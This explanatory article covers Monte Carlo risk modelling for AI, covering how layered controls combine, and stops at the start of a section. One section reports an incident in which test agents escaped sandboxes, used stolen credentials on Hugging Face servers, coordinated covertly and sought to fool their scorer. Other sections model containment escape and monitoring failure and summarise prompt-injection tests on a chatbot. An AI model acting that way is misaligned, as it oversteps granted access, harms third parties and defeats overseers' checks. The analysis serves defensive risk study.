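# How Monte Carlo models of AI risk combine several controls: separate attack stages and overlapping controls

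## How a simulated AI risk estimate is built

Quantitative risk modelling estimates numerically how often a particular kind of harm will occur and how large it will be. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have used it for decades, but it is new to AI. Developers of advanced AI models usually measure what a model can do and set safeguards for each level of capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach does not measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

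A model that measures risk starts from a *risk scenario*, a specific way in which harm comes about, including who acts, what they target and which steps they take. For example, "a criminal group enters a mid-sized company through an unpatched web server, encrypts its files and demands a ransom" is specific enough, while "AI-assisted cybercrime" is too vague. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario as an ordered chain of events leading from a hazard (a source of risk, such as a dangerous capability of an AI model) to a concrete harm.

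A *stage* is a step that must succeed before the scenario can go on to the next. A *control*, also called a mitigation, safeguard or barrier, is any measure that lowers a scenario's frequency, chance of success or harm. Its *pass rate* is the share of attempts that get past it, so a control that stops 80% of attempts has a pass rate of 20%. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

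Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compute risk as a product of three terms:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × probability that the whole chain succeeds × harm per success

The middle term is the product of the stage probabilities, provided that each is the probability of succeeding at that stage given that the earlier stages succeeded. Harm can be in dollars, deaths or any other unit, as long as it is the same throughout.

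### One run by hand

In an invented scenario, an attack has three stages: the attacker gets into a network, gains administrator rights, and makes the victim pay. The equation then has five inputs (attempts per year, a probability for each stage, and harm). Nobody knows any of them exactly, so the modeller gives each one a range and a most likely value. Attempts per year, for example, might range from 20 to 90, with 40 the most likely.

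Monte Carlo simulation means drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times and computing the result each time. Suppose the first draw gives 50 attempts, stage probabilities of 40%, 50% and 25%, and a harm of $200,000. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 5%. Fifty attempts yield 2.5 successes a year on average, and the expected loss is $500,000. The computer stores that figure and draws again. Five such runs, all invented, might look like this:

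| Run | Attempts per year | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole chain | Harm per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40% | 50% | 25% | 5.0% | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 9.0% | $400,000 | $2,880,000 |
| 3 | 30 | 30% | 40% | 20% | 2.4% | $150,000 | $108,000 |
| 4 | 60 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4.0% | $250,000 | $600,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6.0% | $300,000 | $720,000 |

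The mean of the five runs is about $962,000, which is higher than four of them. Run 2 raises the mean because several of its inputs happened to be high at once, and the equation multiplies them.

A quicker calculation that skips the simulation and puts only the most likely value of each input into the equation would usually give the wrong answer, because many of these ranges stretch further upwards than downwards. Modellers often fit such three-point estimates with the PERT distribution, a bell-like curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. For the attempts above, the mean is (20 + 160 + 90) / 6 = 45, which is higher than the most likely value of 40. The gap grows as more inputs of this kind are multiplied together.

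### What thousands of runs give

Ten thousand runs produce a distribution of losses. Modellers report its mean, an interval such as the range that holds the middle 90% of the runs, and a *loss exceedance curve*, which gives the probability that losses exceed each amount. Of the five runs above, all exceed $100,000, three exceed $550,000 and one exceeds $1 million, so their curve passes through 100%, 60% and 20% at those amounts. A regulator who tolerates at most a 10% chance of losses above some sum can use the curve to check whether the estimated risk is within that limit.

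The meaning of the percentages depends on what varied from run to run. Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. The first is uncertainty about a parameter, such as whether the chance of getting through stage 1 is 30% or 50%. More data would reduce it. The second is chance variation between outcomes, which remains even when every parameter is known. For example, with the inputs fixed at the values of run 1, there are 50 independent attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. That gives an average of 2.5 successes a year and an expected annual loss of $500,000, but actual losses vary. By the binomial formula, about 8% of years would have no successes, and about 10% would have five or more, with losses of at least $1 million.

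A simulation can cover both kinds of uncertainty with two nested loops. The outer loop draws the parameters, and the inner loop draws what happens given those parameters. Murray and colleagues run only the outer loop, to keep the model simple. Their distributions therefore show how unsure the experts are about the *average* annual loss. If an exceedance curve from such a model showed 10% at some amount, that would mean a 10% probability that the long-run average is above that amount. The probability that next year's loss will exceed that amount can be very different when losses are rare and very large. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total risk where a few extreme events account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

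### SaferAI's six-step method

The main published example of this approach comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Its method has six steps.

To choose scenarios, the modellers combine lists of actors, targets and types of attack. In cybersecurity, the lists they cite give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They cut these down by historical frequency and plausibility, and keep scenarios where they expect AI to help the attacker.

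Decomposition splits each scenario into four kinds of factor: the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability of each stage, and the damage per success. Multiplying the first two gives the attempts per year in the basic equation. Where a stage has several *routes* (alternative ways for an attacker to get through it), special gates combine them. The modellers must judge how finely to divide a scenario. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI capability, but experts may each imagine a different mechanism behind them, in which case the stages together don't describe an attack that could really happen. The modellers also leave out any stage whose failures another stage already covers, to avoid counting the same failure twice.

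For the baseline, they estimate every factor in a world where attackers get no meaningful help from AI, using incident reports, past rates and expert review. To test the review, they falsified three of twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer's comments on all three were closer to the original values than to the false ones. This is mildly reassuring, but he was a single expert and knew beforehand that some values might be false.

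The modellers link the factors to a particular AI system using measurable risk indicators. They use benchmarks for this, which are standard sets of tasks on which anyone can score a model.

*Expert estimates.* For each factor, experts consider a series of benchmark tasks of rising difficulty. For each task, they estimate what the factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task reliably but none harder. They give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Then they discuss their answers as a group and estimate again.

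*Simulation.* The modellers fit a distribution to each expert's answer and then run the Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, they draw the values of all the factors from one expert's distributions.

### The nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the best unit of a leading state. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen credentials, denial-of-service attacks, and two versions each of ransomware and electricity network sabotage, one with a small target and one with a large target. They measured harm as economic damage in US dollars and took the attack stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attacker tactics.

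The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies shows how such inputs are estimated. The modellers start from an assumed 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They estimate that about 200 of these are professional groups of some ten people, that 80 of those target companies of this size, that 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and that about 10 of those break in through software vulnerabilities. They use 10 as the most likely number of actors, in a range from 1 to 40. For attempts per group per year, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400, and the modellers settled on 200, in a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year, while multiplying the low ends gives 75 and the high ends 20,000.

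The stage probabilities without AI include 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for the final encryption. Their product is about 11%, close to the 10% that the modellers assume elsewhere for the technical part of the attack. About 30% of victims then pay the ransom.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk is higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimates rise markedly again for an AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks. In some scenarios the increase comes from more attackers and attempts, and in others from a higher chance of success or greater damage. The estimated risk falls in the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall looks like an artefact, because the estimates with AI have narrower and more symmetrical ranges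 than the skewed baseline, and shortening a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value doesn't change.

Those estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five different specialists. Nine human experts worked through only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies. Where both groups made estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If actors, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the result would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3% of what it should be. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which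 seems right given how much the estimates differ.

### Where a control enters the equation

Estimates of how much a control reduces risk proportionally are more reliable than estimates of the total risk. The equation multiplies its factors together, so a control that halves one factor halves the loss in every run, whatever the other inputs are. Researchers can therefore study the proportional effect of controls without knowing how large the risk is.

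A control can act on any of the three terms. The police operation that disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024 acted on frequency by reducing the number of active attackers. Patching a web server acts on the probability of success, and a rehearsed recovery plan that shortens the outage acts on harm. Touzet and colleagues similarly distinguish preventive barriers, which come before the critical event, from mitigative ones, which come after it. Some measures could be entered under more than one term. For example, offline backups may make the encryption stage fail, or they may only cut the cost of recovery. A modeller who enters their full effect under both probability of success and harm counts it twice.

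In run 1 above, halving any of the three terms reduces the expected loss from $500,000 to $250,000. Halving the number of attempts or the chance of success also lowers the probability of at least one successful attack in a year from 92% to 72%. Halving the harm leaves that probability at 92% but reduces the loss from each successful attack.

The nine cyber models leave out safeguards built into the AI and assume that attackers have full use of it, on the grounds that determined users could still get around the restrictions of leading AI models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding safeguards later as one more factor, the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. That factor should multiply only the risk that AI adds, because an attacker stopped by the safeguards can carry on without AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a scenario costs $1 million a year without AI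 and $3 million with it, and that an attacker has a 20% chance of obtaining unrestricted access. The residual risk is then $1 million + 0.2 × $2 million = $1.4 million. Multiplying the whole $3 million by 0.2 would give $600,000, which is too low because the risk without AI is already $1 million.

Real systems have several controls, and their makers usually test each one alone. Suppose one control stops 80% of attempts and another stops 50%. Their combined effect depends on their *overlap*, the degree to which they stop the same attempts, and more generally on *dependence*, which means that the failure of one control, or the success of one stage, changes the probability that another fails or succeeds. Modellers commonly use one of two simple rules. Under the *multiplication rule*, the combined pass rate is the product of the individual pass rates, here 20% × 50% = 10%. Under the *maximum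 rule*, the combined reduction is that of the strongest control alone, so the second control adds nothing and the pass rate stays at 20%.

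## Controls at different stages of an attack: when reductions multiply

The multiplication rule suits controls that act on different stages of an attack. It follows from the chain rule of probability, provided that the modeller measures each control's pass rate on the attempts that got past the earlier controls.

### From the chain rule to the multiplication rule

The probability of B given A means the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A. Multiplying both sides by the probability of A gives

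P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and doing the same again for a third event gives the chain rule for an attack with three stages:

P(all three stages) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

The chain rule holds for any events, however strongly they depend on each other. Independence is the special case in which attempts that passed stage 1 are as likely to pass stage 2 as attempts in general.

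Counting attempts shows how controls enter. Take 1,000 attempts at the invented attack from the previous section, with the stage probabilities of run 1. Of the 1,000, 40% or 400 get into the network, half of those (200) gain administrator rights, and a quarter of those (50) make the victim pay. Now add a control on the break-in with a pass rate of 20%, and a control on administrator rights with a pass rate of 50%. Only 80 attempts get in. Without the second control, 40 of them would gain administrator rights, but it lets through only half of those, which leaves 20. A quarter of the 20, or 5, make the victim pay. Successes have fallen from 50 to 5, so the two controls together let through 10%, which is 20% × 50%. If p stands for a stage's probability without controls and r for a control's pass rate, the same calculation reads

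(r₁ × p₁) × (r₂ × p₂) × p₃ = (r₁ × r₂) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

The formula requires each later control's pass rate, and the probability of each later stage, to be measured on the attempts that reach it with the earlier controls in place. The 50% pass rate therefore has to hold for the 80 attempts that got past the first control, not just for the 400 that would have arrived without it. The 25% at the last stage has to hold for the 20 attempts still running at that point, although no control acts there.

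### Why different stages are not enough

Two controls can sit at different stages and still fail this condition. Suppose a company protects its payment system with a code sent to an employee's phone at login, and sends a second code to the same phone before any large transfer. Testers try each check separately on the same 1,000 invented attempts, and each lets through 200. The multiplication rule gives a combined pass rate of 20% × 20% = 4%, or 40 attempts. But if the 200 attackers who got through the login did so by taking over the phone, they can confirm the transfer as well, and all 200 succeed. The 4% is wrong because it uses the second check's pass rate among all 1,000 attempts. The chain rule uses the pass rate among the 200 that reach the second check, which is 100%, and gives the correct result of 20% × 100% = 20%.

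Dependence can also help the defender. An attacker who gets through a login by guessing thousands of passwords leaves an obvious trail, so a later alarm may catch a larger share of these attackers than it does in a separate test. Multiplying the separately measured rates would then overstate the risk.

Chemical engineers have long had the same problem. Layer of protection analysis, a common method for estimating risk in chemical plants, counts a safety barrier's risk reduction only if the barrier is independent of the other barriers and of the event that starts the accident. According to *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis*, many plants have barriers that depend on each other to some extent. Treating these barriers as independent may underestimate the risk, while leaving them out may overestimate it. *Quantifying the Conditional Dependencies between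 Layers of Protections in Event Tree Analysis* (2021) proposes using conditional probabilities instead, which amounts to applying the chain rule directly.

The stage probabilities of Murray and colleagues are already conditional, so their experts have to consider only attackers who have completed the earlier stages, which is harder than thinking of a typical attacker. To keep the computation manageable, Murray and colleagues also leave out some dependencies. For example, more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed, but the model does not link the number of actors to the chance of success.

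### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a real example of an attack with several stages. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The models worked as agents, which can run commands and use tools, and were kept in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. They were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself.

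According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the public internet, starting on July 8. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the agents on July 19, and the company connected them to the break-in the next day.

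Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and the investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

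The message board ran on Artifactory too, so the same service that gave agents a route to the internet let them pass stolen credentials and working exploits from one test run to another. On July 13, agents obtained Artifactory's signing key and forged administrator credentials for the service. This one vulnerable service helped the agents escape the sandbox, get access and keep it, even though these are nominally separate stages.

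Monitoring had a similar gap. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on these tests, so they offered no protection at any stage. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after improving the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

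### A simulation with five stages

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a Monte Carlo model around this incident. Reward hacking means raising one's score without doing what the designers of the task intended. In the model, an external incident happens only if an agent succeeds at all five stages:

| Stage | What has to happen | Log-odds of success |
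|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent chooses a prohibited shortcut | −3.0 + 1.7 × capability + 1.3 × reward pressure + 1.1 × task difficulty |
| Containment escape | It finds a path out of its assigned environment | −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness |
| Usable access | The path gives it credentials or the power to run code | −2.5 + 1.7 × capability + 1.8 × credential weakness |
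| Persistence | It keeps the access long enough to continue | −2.4 + 1.4 × capability + 1.1 × monitoring weakness |
| Detection failure | Monitoring and authorization fail to stop it before it affects an outside system | −1.4 + 2.3 × monitoring weakness + 1.2 × authorization weakness |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.1. They can take any value, and the logistic function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns them back into a probability between 0 and 1. Modellers like this form because they can add up any number of influences without getting a probability above 100%.

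The simulation draws each input from a Beta distribution, which gives values between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b). Capability follows Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 0.625, while reward pressure and task difficulty follow Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57. A control's weakness is 1 minus its strength. The strength of a weak control follows Beta(2, 5), with a mean of 0.29. The strength of a strong control follows Beta(7, 2), with a mean of 0.78, when it is the only strong control, and Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80, when all four are strong.

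Ozer and colleagues ran four configurations 100,000 times each. In every run, the computer draws the inputs, calculates the probability of success at each of the five stages, and then decides at random whether each stage succeeds. The run counts as an incident if all five do. Each run therefore combines uncertainty about the inputs with chance, the two kinds of uncertainty described in the previous section, and the reported rate averages over both.

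| Configuration | Incidents in 100,000 runs | Rate | Share of the weak-controls rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four controls weak | 2,498 | 2.498% | 100% |
| Only isolation strong | 1,868 | 1.868% | 74.8% |
| Only monitoring strong | 1,093 | 1.093% | 43.8% |
| All four controls strong ("layered") | 301 | 0.301% | 12.0% |

The rates carry little information about the real world because Ozer and colleagues chose all the distributions and coefficients by judgement. They present the model as a way to compare configurations. Their 95% interval for the weak configuration, 2.401% to 2.595%, covers only the error from running a finite number of simulations. As a plausibility check, they cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137%, and conclude that their range isn't off by orders of magnitude. This check hardly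 supports the absolute figures, because the weak configuration's rate of 2.498% is 18 times as high, even though Denison and colleagues designed their trials to give the models escalating opportunities.

### The equations at their mean inputs

Putting the mean of every input into the equations shows where the reductions come from. For containment escape with weak isolation, the log-odds are −2.2 + 2.1 × 0.625 + 1.4 × 0.714 = 0.11, which gives a probability of 52.8%. Strong isolation lowers the weakness from 0.714 to 0.222, which lowers the log-odds to −0.58 and the probability to 36.0%. The stage probabilities in the following table are calculated in the same way from the published equations, and the last row repeats the simulated rates for comparison.

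| Stage | Weak | Isolation only | Monitoring only | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 36.2% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Containment escape | 52.8% | 36.0% | 52.8% | 35.3% |
| Usable access | 46.2% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 25.4% |
| Persistence | 32.3% | 32.3% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Detection failure | 75.0% | 75.0% | 49.2% | 33.2% |
| All five, at mean inputs | 2.14% | 1.46% | 0.95% | 0.23% |
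| All five, simulated | 2.50% | 1.87% | 1.09% | 0.30% |

The first row, for reward hacking, is the same throughout. Ozer and colleagues name separating the agent from its evaluator as the main control against reward hacking, but their equation for that stage has no term for it. The layered configuration therefore strengthens controls at only four of the five stages, although they write that layered controls reduce risk at every stage.

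The simulated rates are higher than the rates at mean inputs because capability appears in four of the five equations. With the other inputs at their weak-configuration means, an agent with a capability of 0.4 completes the chain 0.8% of the time, and an agent with a capability of 0.8 completes it 4.1% of the time. Their average is about 2.5%, while an agent with a capability of 0.6 completes it 1.9% of the time. Highly capable agents raise the average by more than weak ones lower it, because in these equations the chance of completing the chain rises faster at higher capability. In a model where that chance levels off at high capability, differences in capability could lower the average instead.

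This also affects how much a control achieves. At mean inputs, strong isolation leaves 68% of the risk (36.0 / 52.8), but in the simulation it leaves 75% (1,868 / 2,498 incidents). Part of the gap arises because isolation helps less in high-capability runs, which produce most of the incidents. By the equations, the 47% of runs with a capability above 0.65 produce about 70% of incidents. Isolation leaves 63% of the risk at a capability of 0.4 but 73% at 0.8, because subtracting the same amount from the log-odds reduces a high probability by a smaller proportion. Averaging the equations over the whole range of capability gives about 70%. The rest of the gap is probably simulation error, since the simulated ratio is uncertain by four or five percentage points in either direction.

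Strong monitoring reduces risk more than strong isolation because it acts on two stages. It lowers the probability of persistence to 67% of its original value and the probability of detection failure to 66%. Multiplying the two gives 0.67 × 0.66 ≈ 44%, and the simulated figure is 43.8%.

The condition on pass rates matters here because the same monitoring system acts at both stages. Agents reach the last stage only if they have kept their access, and some will have kept it because the monitoring missed them. If the system has a blind spot, such as a service whose traffic nobody watches, an agent that hides there during persistence may well stay hidden at the end. The simulation accounts for this only partly. It uses the same monitoring strength at both stages within a run, but given that strength, it treats the two failures as independent. If agents that got through once always got through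 again, monitoring would have no effect at the last stage. Strong monitoring would then leave 67% of the risk instead of 44%, and the incident rate at mean inputs would be 1.4% instead of 0.95%.

Ozer and colleagues also rank the inputs by how strongly each correlates with an incident in the weak configuration. The correlation is 0.088 for capability, 0.034 for monitoring weakness, 0.022 for credential weakness, 0.013 for isolation weakness and 0.005 for authorization weakness. The last is hard to tell from zero with 100,000 runs, yet in their abstract they list authorization among the most influential weaknesses. Capability enters four of their equations and monitoring two, while authorization enters one, with a small coefficient. The ranking largely reflects these modeling choices, so it does not show which weaknesses matter most in real systems.

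### Two controls on the same stage

Isolation and credential control act on different stages of an attack, so for any fixed set of inputs their effects multiply exactly. Monitoring and authorization both act on detection failure, where the equation adds their effects in log-odds. Together, they reduce the probability of detection failure more than multiplying their separate effects would suggest.

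With both controls at their weak mean, the probability of detection failure is 75%. Raising only monitoring to a strength of 0.8 lowers it to 48%, or 64% of the original. Raising only authorization to 0.8 lowers it to 62%, or 82% of the original. With both raised to 0.8, the equation gives 33%, whereas multiplying the two reductions would give about 40% (0.75 × 0.64 × 0.82).

The reason is the shape of the logistic function. Strong authorization multiplies the odds of detection failure by 0.54, however strong the monitoring is, but the same change in odds reduces the probability proportionally less when the odds are high. With weak monitoring, authorization reduces the odds from 3 to 1.6 and the probability from 75% to 62%. With strong monitoring, it reduces the odds from 0.92 to 0.50 and the probability from 48% to 33%. The probability of detection failure therefore falls to 82% of its previous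 value when monitoring is weak and to 69% when monitoring is strong.

Two real controls might behave like that. Good monitoring could, for instance, give the person who approves an action better information about what the agent has been doing. But they might equally well overlap, with the approver relying on the same logs as the monitoring system and missing the same things. If authorization caught nothing that monitoring missed, the probability would stay at 48%, as under the maximum rule. The three assumptions carry through to the layered total at mean inputs:

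| How monitoring and authorization combine | Detection failure | All five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds add, as in the model | 33% | 0.23% |
| Pass rates multiply | 40% | 0.27% |
| Only the stronger counts | 48% | 0.33% |

The highest total is more than 40% above the lowest, although the only difference is how two controls combine at one stage. Ozer and colleagues give no evidence for the additive form in particular. They use logistic equations to keep probabilities between zero and one, and the way the controls reinforce each other is a side effect of that choice.

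### What the robustness test leaves fixed

To check whether their main finding depended on the numbers they had chosen, Ozer and colleagues multiplied every coefficient in the five equations, including the constants, by its own random factor between 0.75 and 1.25. They generated 300 sets of coefficients this way and simulated each configuration 10,000 times per set. Layered controls had the lowest incident rate in all 300 sets, and weak controls had the highest. Compared with weak controls, layered controls reduced the incident rate by a median of 87.3%, with a range of 73.9% to 98.3%.

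A factor between 0.75 and 1.25 never changes a coefficient's sign, so a stronger control lowers the probability of an incident in every draw. The layered configuration's controls are all at least as strong as those of the other configurations, so it has the lowest expected rate whatever the factors, and only simulation error could have put another configuration first. The range of the reduction is more informative than the ranking, because it shows that moderate errors in the coefficients could change the estimated reduction by about ten percentage points but would still leave it large.

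The test does not change the structure of the equations. In all 300 draws, monitoring and authorization still add in log-odds, and the four control strengths still vary independently. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that the stages share only capability and monitoring as common drivers, and that dependence in a real deployment could be stronger. They give the example of a single misconfiguration that weakens isolation, credentials and monitoring at once.

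The published equations give an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose each of the four strong controls is in fact weak in one deployment out of five. If the controls fail independently, the incident rate at mean inputs is 0.43%. If one misconfiguration disables all four, again in one deployment out of five, the rate is 0.8 × 0.23% + 0.2 × 2.14% = 0.61%. The risk is over 40% higher in the second case even though each control fails equally often in both, so testing the controls one at a time would not reveal the difference.

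## Controls that stop the same attacks: when only the strongest counts

Two controls that screen the same attempts, like monitoring and authorization in the model above, can overlap a little or a lot, and testing each one separately doesn't show how much.

### Two filters and 1,000 attempts

Suppose filters A and B examine the same 1,000 attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if it gets past both. A stops 80% of them and misses 200, while B stops 60% and misses 400. The number of successes is the number of attempts that both filters miss, and B's 40% pass rate alone does not determine it.

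If B inspects a random 60% of all attempts and catches everything it inspects, the two filters are independent. B then catches 60% of the attempts that A misses, and 80 attempts succeed.

If both filters search for known attack patterns and B uses a shortened copy of A's list, they are nested. B stops none of the attacks that A misses, so all 200 of them succeed.

The filters can also be complementary. Suppose 800 of the attempts are in English, and A stops all of these but none in other languages. B stops all 200 attempts in other languages and half of the English ones, again 600 in total. Together, the two filters stop every attempt.

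| | Independent | Nested | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters stop it | 480 | 600 | 400 |
| Only A stops it | 320 | 200 | 400 |
| Only B stops it | 120 | 0 | 200 |
| Neither stops it | 80 | 200 | 0 |
| Joint pass rate | 8% | 20% | 0% |

A stops 800 attempts and B stops 600 in each column, so testing the filters one at a time would give the same two results for every column.

The nested and complementary cases are the extremes. If q₁ and q₂ are the two pass rates and q₁₂ is the joint pass rate, then for any kind of dependence

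max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 1) ≤ q₁₂ ≤ min(q₁, q₂)

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because an attempt that gets past both filters must also get past the stronger one, which lets through only min(q₁, q₂). The lower bound is above zero only when the two pass rates add up to more than 100%, because some attempts must then get past both filters. With pass rates of 70% and 50%, for example, at least 20% of attempts get past both.

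The maximum rule gives an upper bound on the joint pass rate. The bound is exact when the stronger control stops everything the weaker one stops, and too high otherwise. The rule is a safe assumption only if adding the second control doesn't make the first less effective. A human reviewer who knows that a filter has already screened the messages may read them less carefully. If the reviewer was the stronger control, the pair can then let through more than the reviewer alone did.

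### The joint pass rate and its correlation

Most real pairs of controls lie somewhere between these cases. To describe how far the misses of two filters coincide, give each attempt a 1 if A misses it and a 0 if A stops it, and do the same for B. The average of A's numbers is its pass rate q₁, and their variance is q₁(1 − q₁). Multiplying an attempt's two numbers gives 1 only if both filters miss it, so the average of these products is the joint pass rate. The correlation between the two sets of numbers, ρ, is therefore

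ρ = (q₁₂ − q₁q₂) / √(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

and solving for the joint pass rate gives

q₁₂ = q₁q₂ + ρ·√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

This formula is exact, and with ρ = 0 it becomes the multiplication rule. For filters A and B the square root is about 0.196, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a joint pass rate of 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.196, or about 14%. Testers can measure ρ directly by running several AI safeguards on the same attempts.

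The correlation ρ usually can't reach 1, because the two filters would have to miss exactly the same attempts. A misses 200 and B misses 400, so even in the nested case B misses 200 attempts that A stops. Setting q₁₂ to its upper bound of 20% gives the highest possible correlation between them, (0.20 − 0.08) / 0.196 ≈ 0.61. In general, if q₁ is the lower of the two pass rates, the maximum is √(q₁(1 − q₂) / (q₂(1 − q₁))). A correlation of 0.6 between A and B therefore means almost complete nesting and a joint pass rate of 19.8%. Between two filters that each let through 20%, the same correlation gives a joint pass rate of 13.6%, well below the upper bound of 20%. The minimum correlation for A and B is about −0.41, in the complementary case.

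A small correlation between controls causes a larger relative error in the multiplication rule when each control is strong on its own. With ρ = 0.1, the joint pass rate of A and B rises by a quarter, from 8% to 10%. Two controls that each let through only 1% would have a joint pass rate of 0.01% if they were independent. With ρ = 0.1 it is 0.109%, almost eleven times as high.

With three or more controls, the correlations between pairs no longer determine what share of attacks gets past all of them. Suppose attacks come in four equally common types. Control A misses types 1 and 2, B misses types 1 and 3, and C misses types 1 and 4. Each control lets through 50% of attacks, and each pair lets through only type 1, or 25%, as it would if the controls were independent. But all three together also let through 25%, twice the 12.5% that multiplication gives. If C misses types 2 and 3 instead, each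 pair still lets through 25%, but no attack gets past all three.

### Three controls on a document chatbot

A chatbot test shows how much the combining rule can matter with measured data. In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) built a chatbot that answers questions by looking up documents and passing them to a small language model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Its document store held 100,000 lines of made-up names and US social security numbers. If no document matched a question well enough, the model answered without one.

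They attacked the chatbot with Garak, a tool that sends a language model adversarial prompts and scores the answers. The attacks fell into five classes. Personal data leak attacks are attempts to extract the names and numbers. Prompt injection gives the model instructions that override its own, and latent injection hides such instructions in background material given to the model. Divergence attacks are meant to make the model repeat a string of text over and over. In attack generation, a second model writes prompts designed to cause particular failures.

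Moulton and colleagues ran these attacks on the unprotected chatbot and then on three versions with one control each. For access control, which normally checks whether a user may see a document, they simply made the store of personal data unreachable. For redaction, a program called Presidio found and replaced names and other sensitive details in retrieved documents before the model saw them. The third control, NeMo Guardrails, checked the finished answer against a set of rules. The number of successful attacks was as follows:

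| Attack class | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leak | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

They turned these counts into probabilities with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). The rule never gives 0% or 100%. For example, it gives 1/52, or 1.9%, after no successes in 50 attempts.

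The model assigns each class of attack a triangular distribution of losses, defined by a lowest, most likely and highest value, based on a 2024 IBM report on data breaches. A leak of personal data costs at least $5,000, most likely $50,000 and at most $500,000, with a mean of $185,000. Each of 10,000 simulation runs randomly determines whether the attack succeeds and, if it does, draws a loss from the distribution. The expected losses, added up over one attack of each class, were $313,712 with no control, $18,966 with access control, $134,425 with redaction and $312,256 with guardrails.

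The guardrails did almost nothing in the configuration tested, so they would add almost nothing to another control under either rule. Why access control worked against prompt injection is harder to explain. Moulton and colleagues say it limits the harmful material that can reach the model, but in their test it only closed the document store, and the prompts still reached the model. The result may be partly due to how this chatbot handled retrieved text.

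### Access control and redaction together

Moulton and colleagues never tested two controls at once, so the combined effect of access control and redaction has to be estimated from the separate results for each. There are several ways to do this. The estimates below are calculated from the study's published losses.

The simplest way to combine the two controls is to multiply the shares of the loss that each leaves. Access control leaves 6.0% of the original loss and redaction leaves 42.8%, so together they would leave 2.6%, or about $8,100. Adding the savings gives an impossible answer, because access control saves $294,746 and redaction saves $179,287, which together exceed the original loss by about $160,000.

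The other two ways combine the controls separately in each attack class and then add up the classes:

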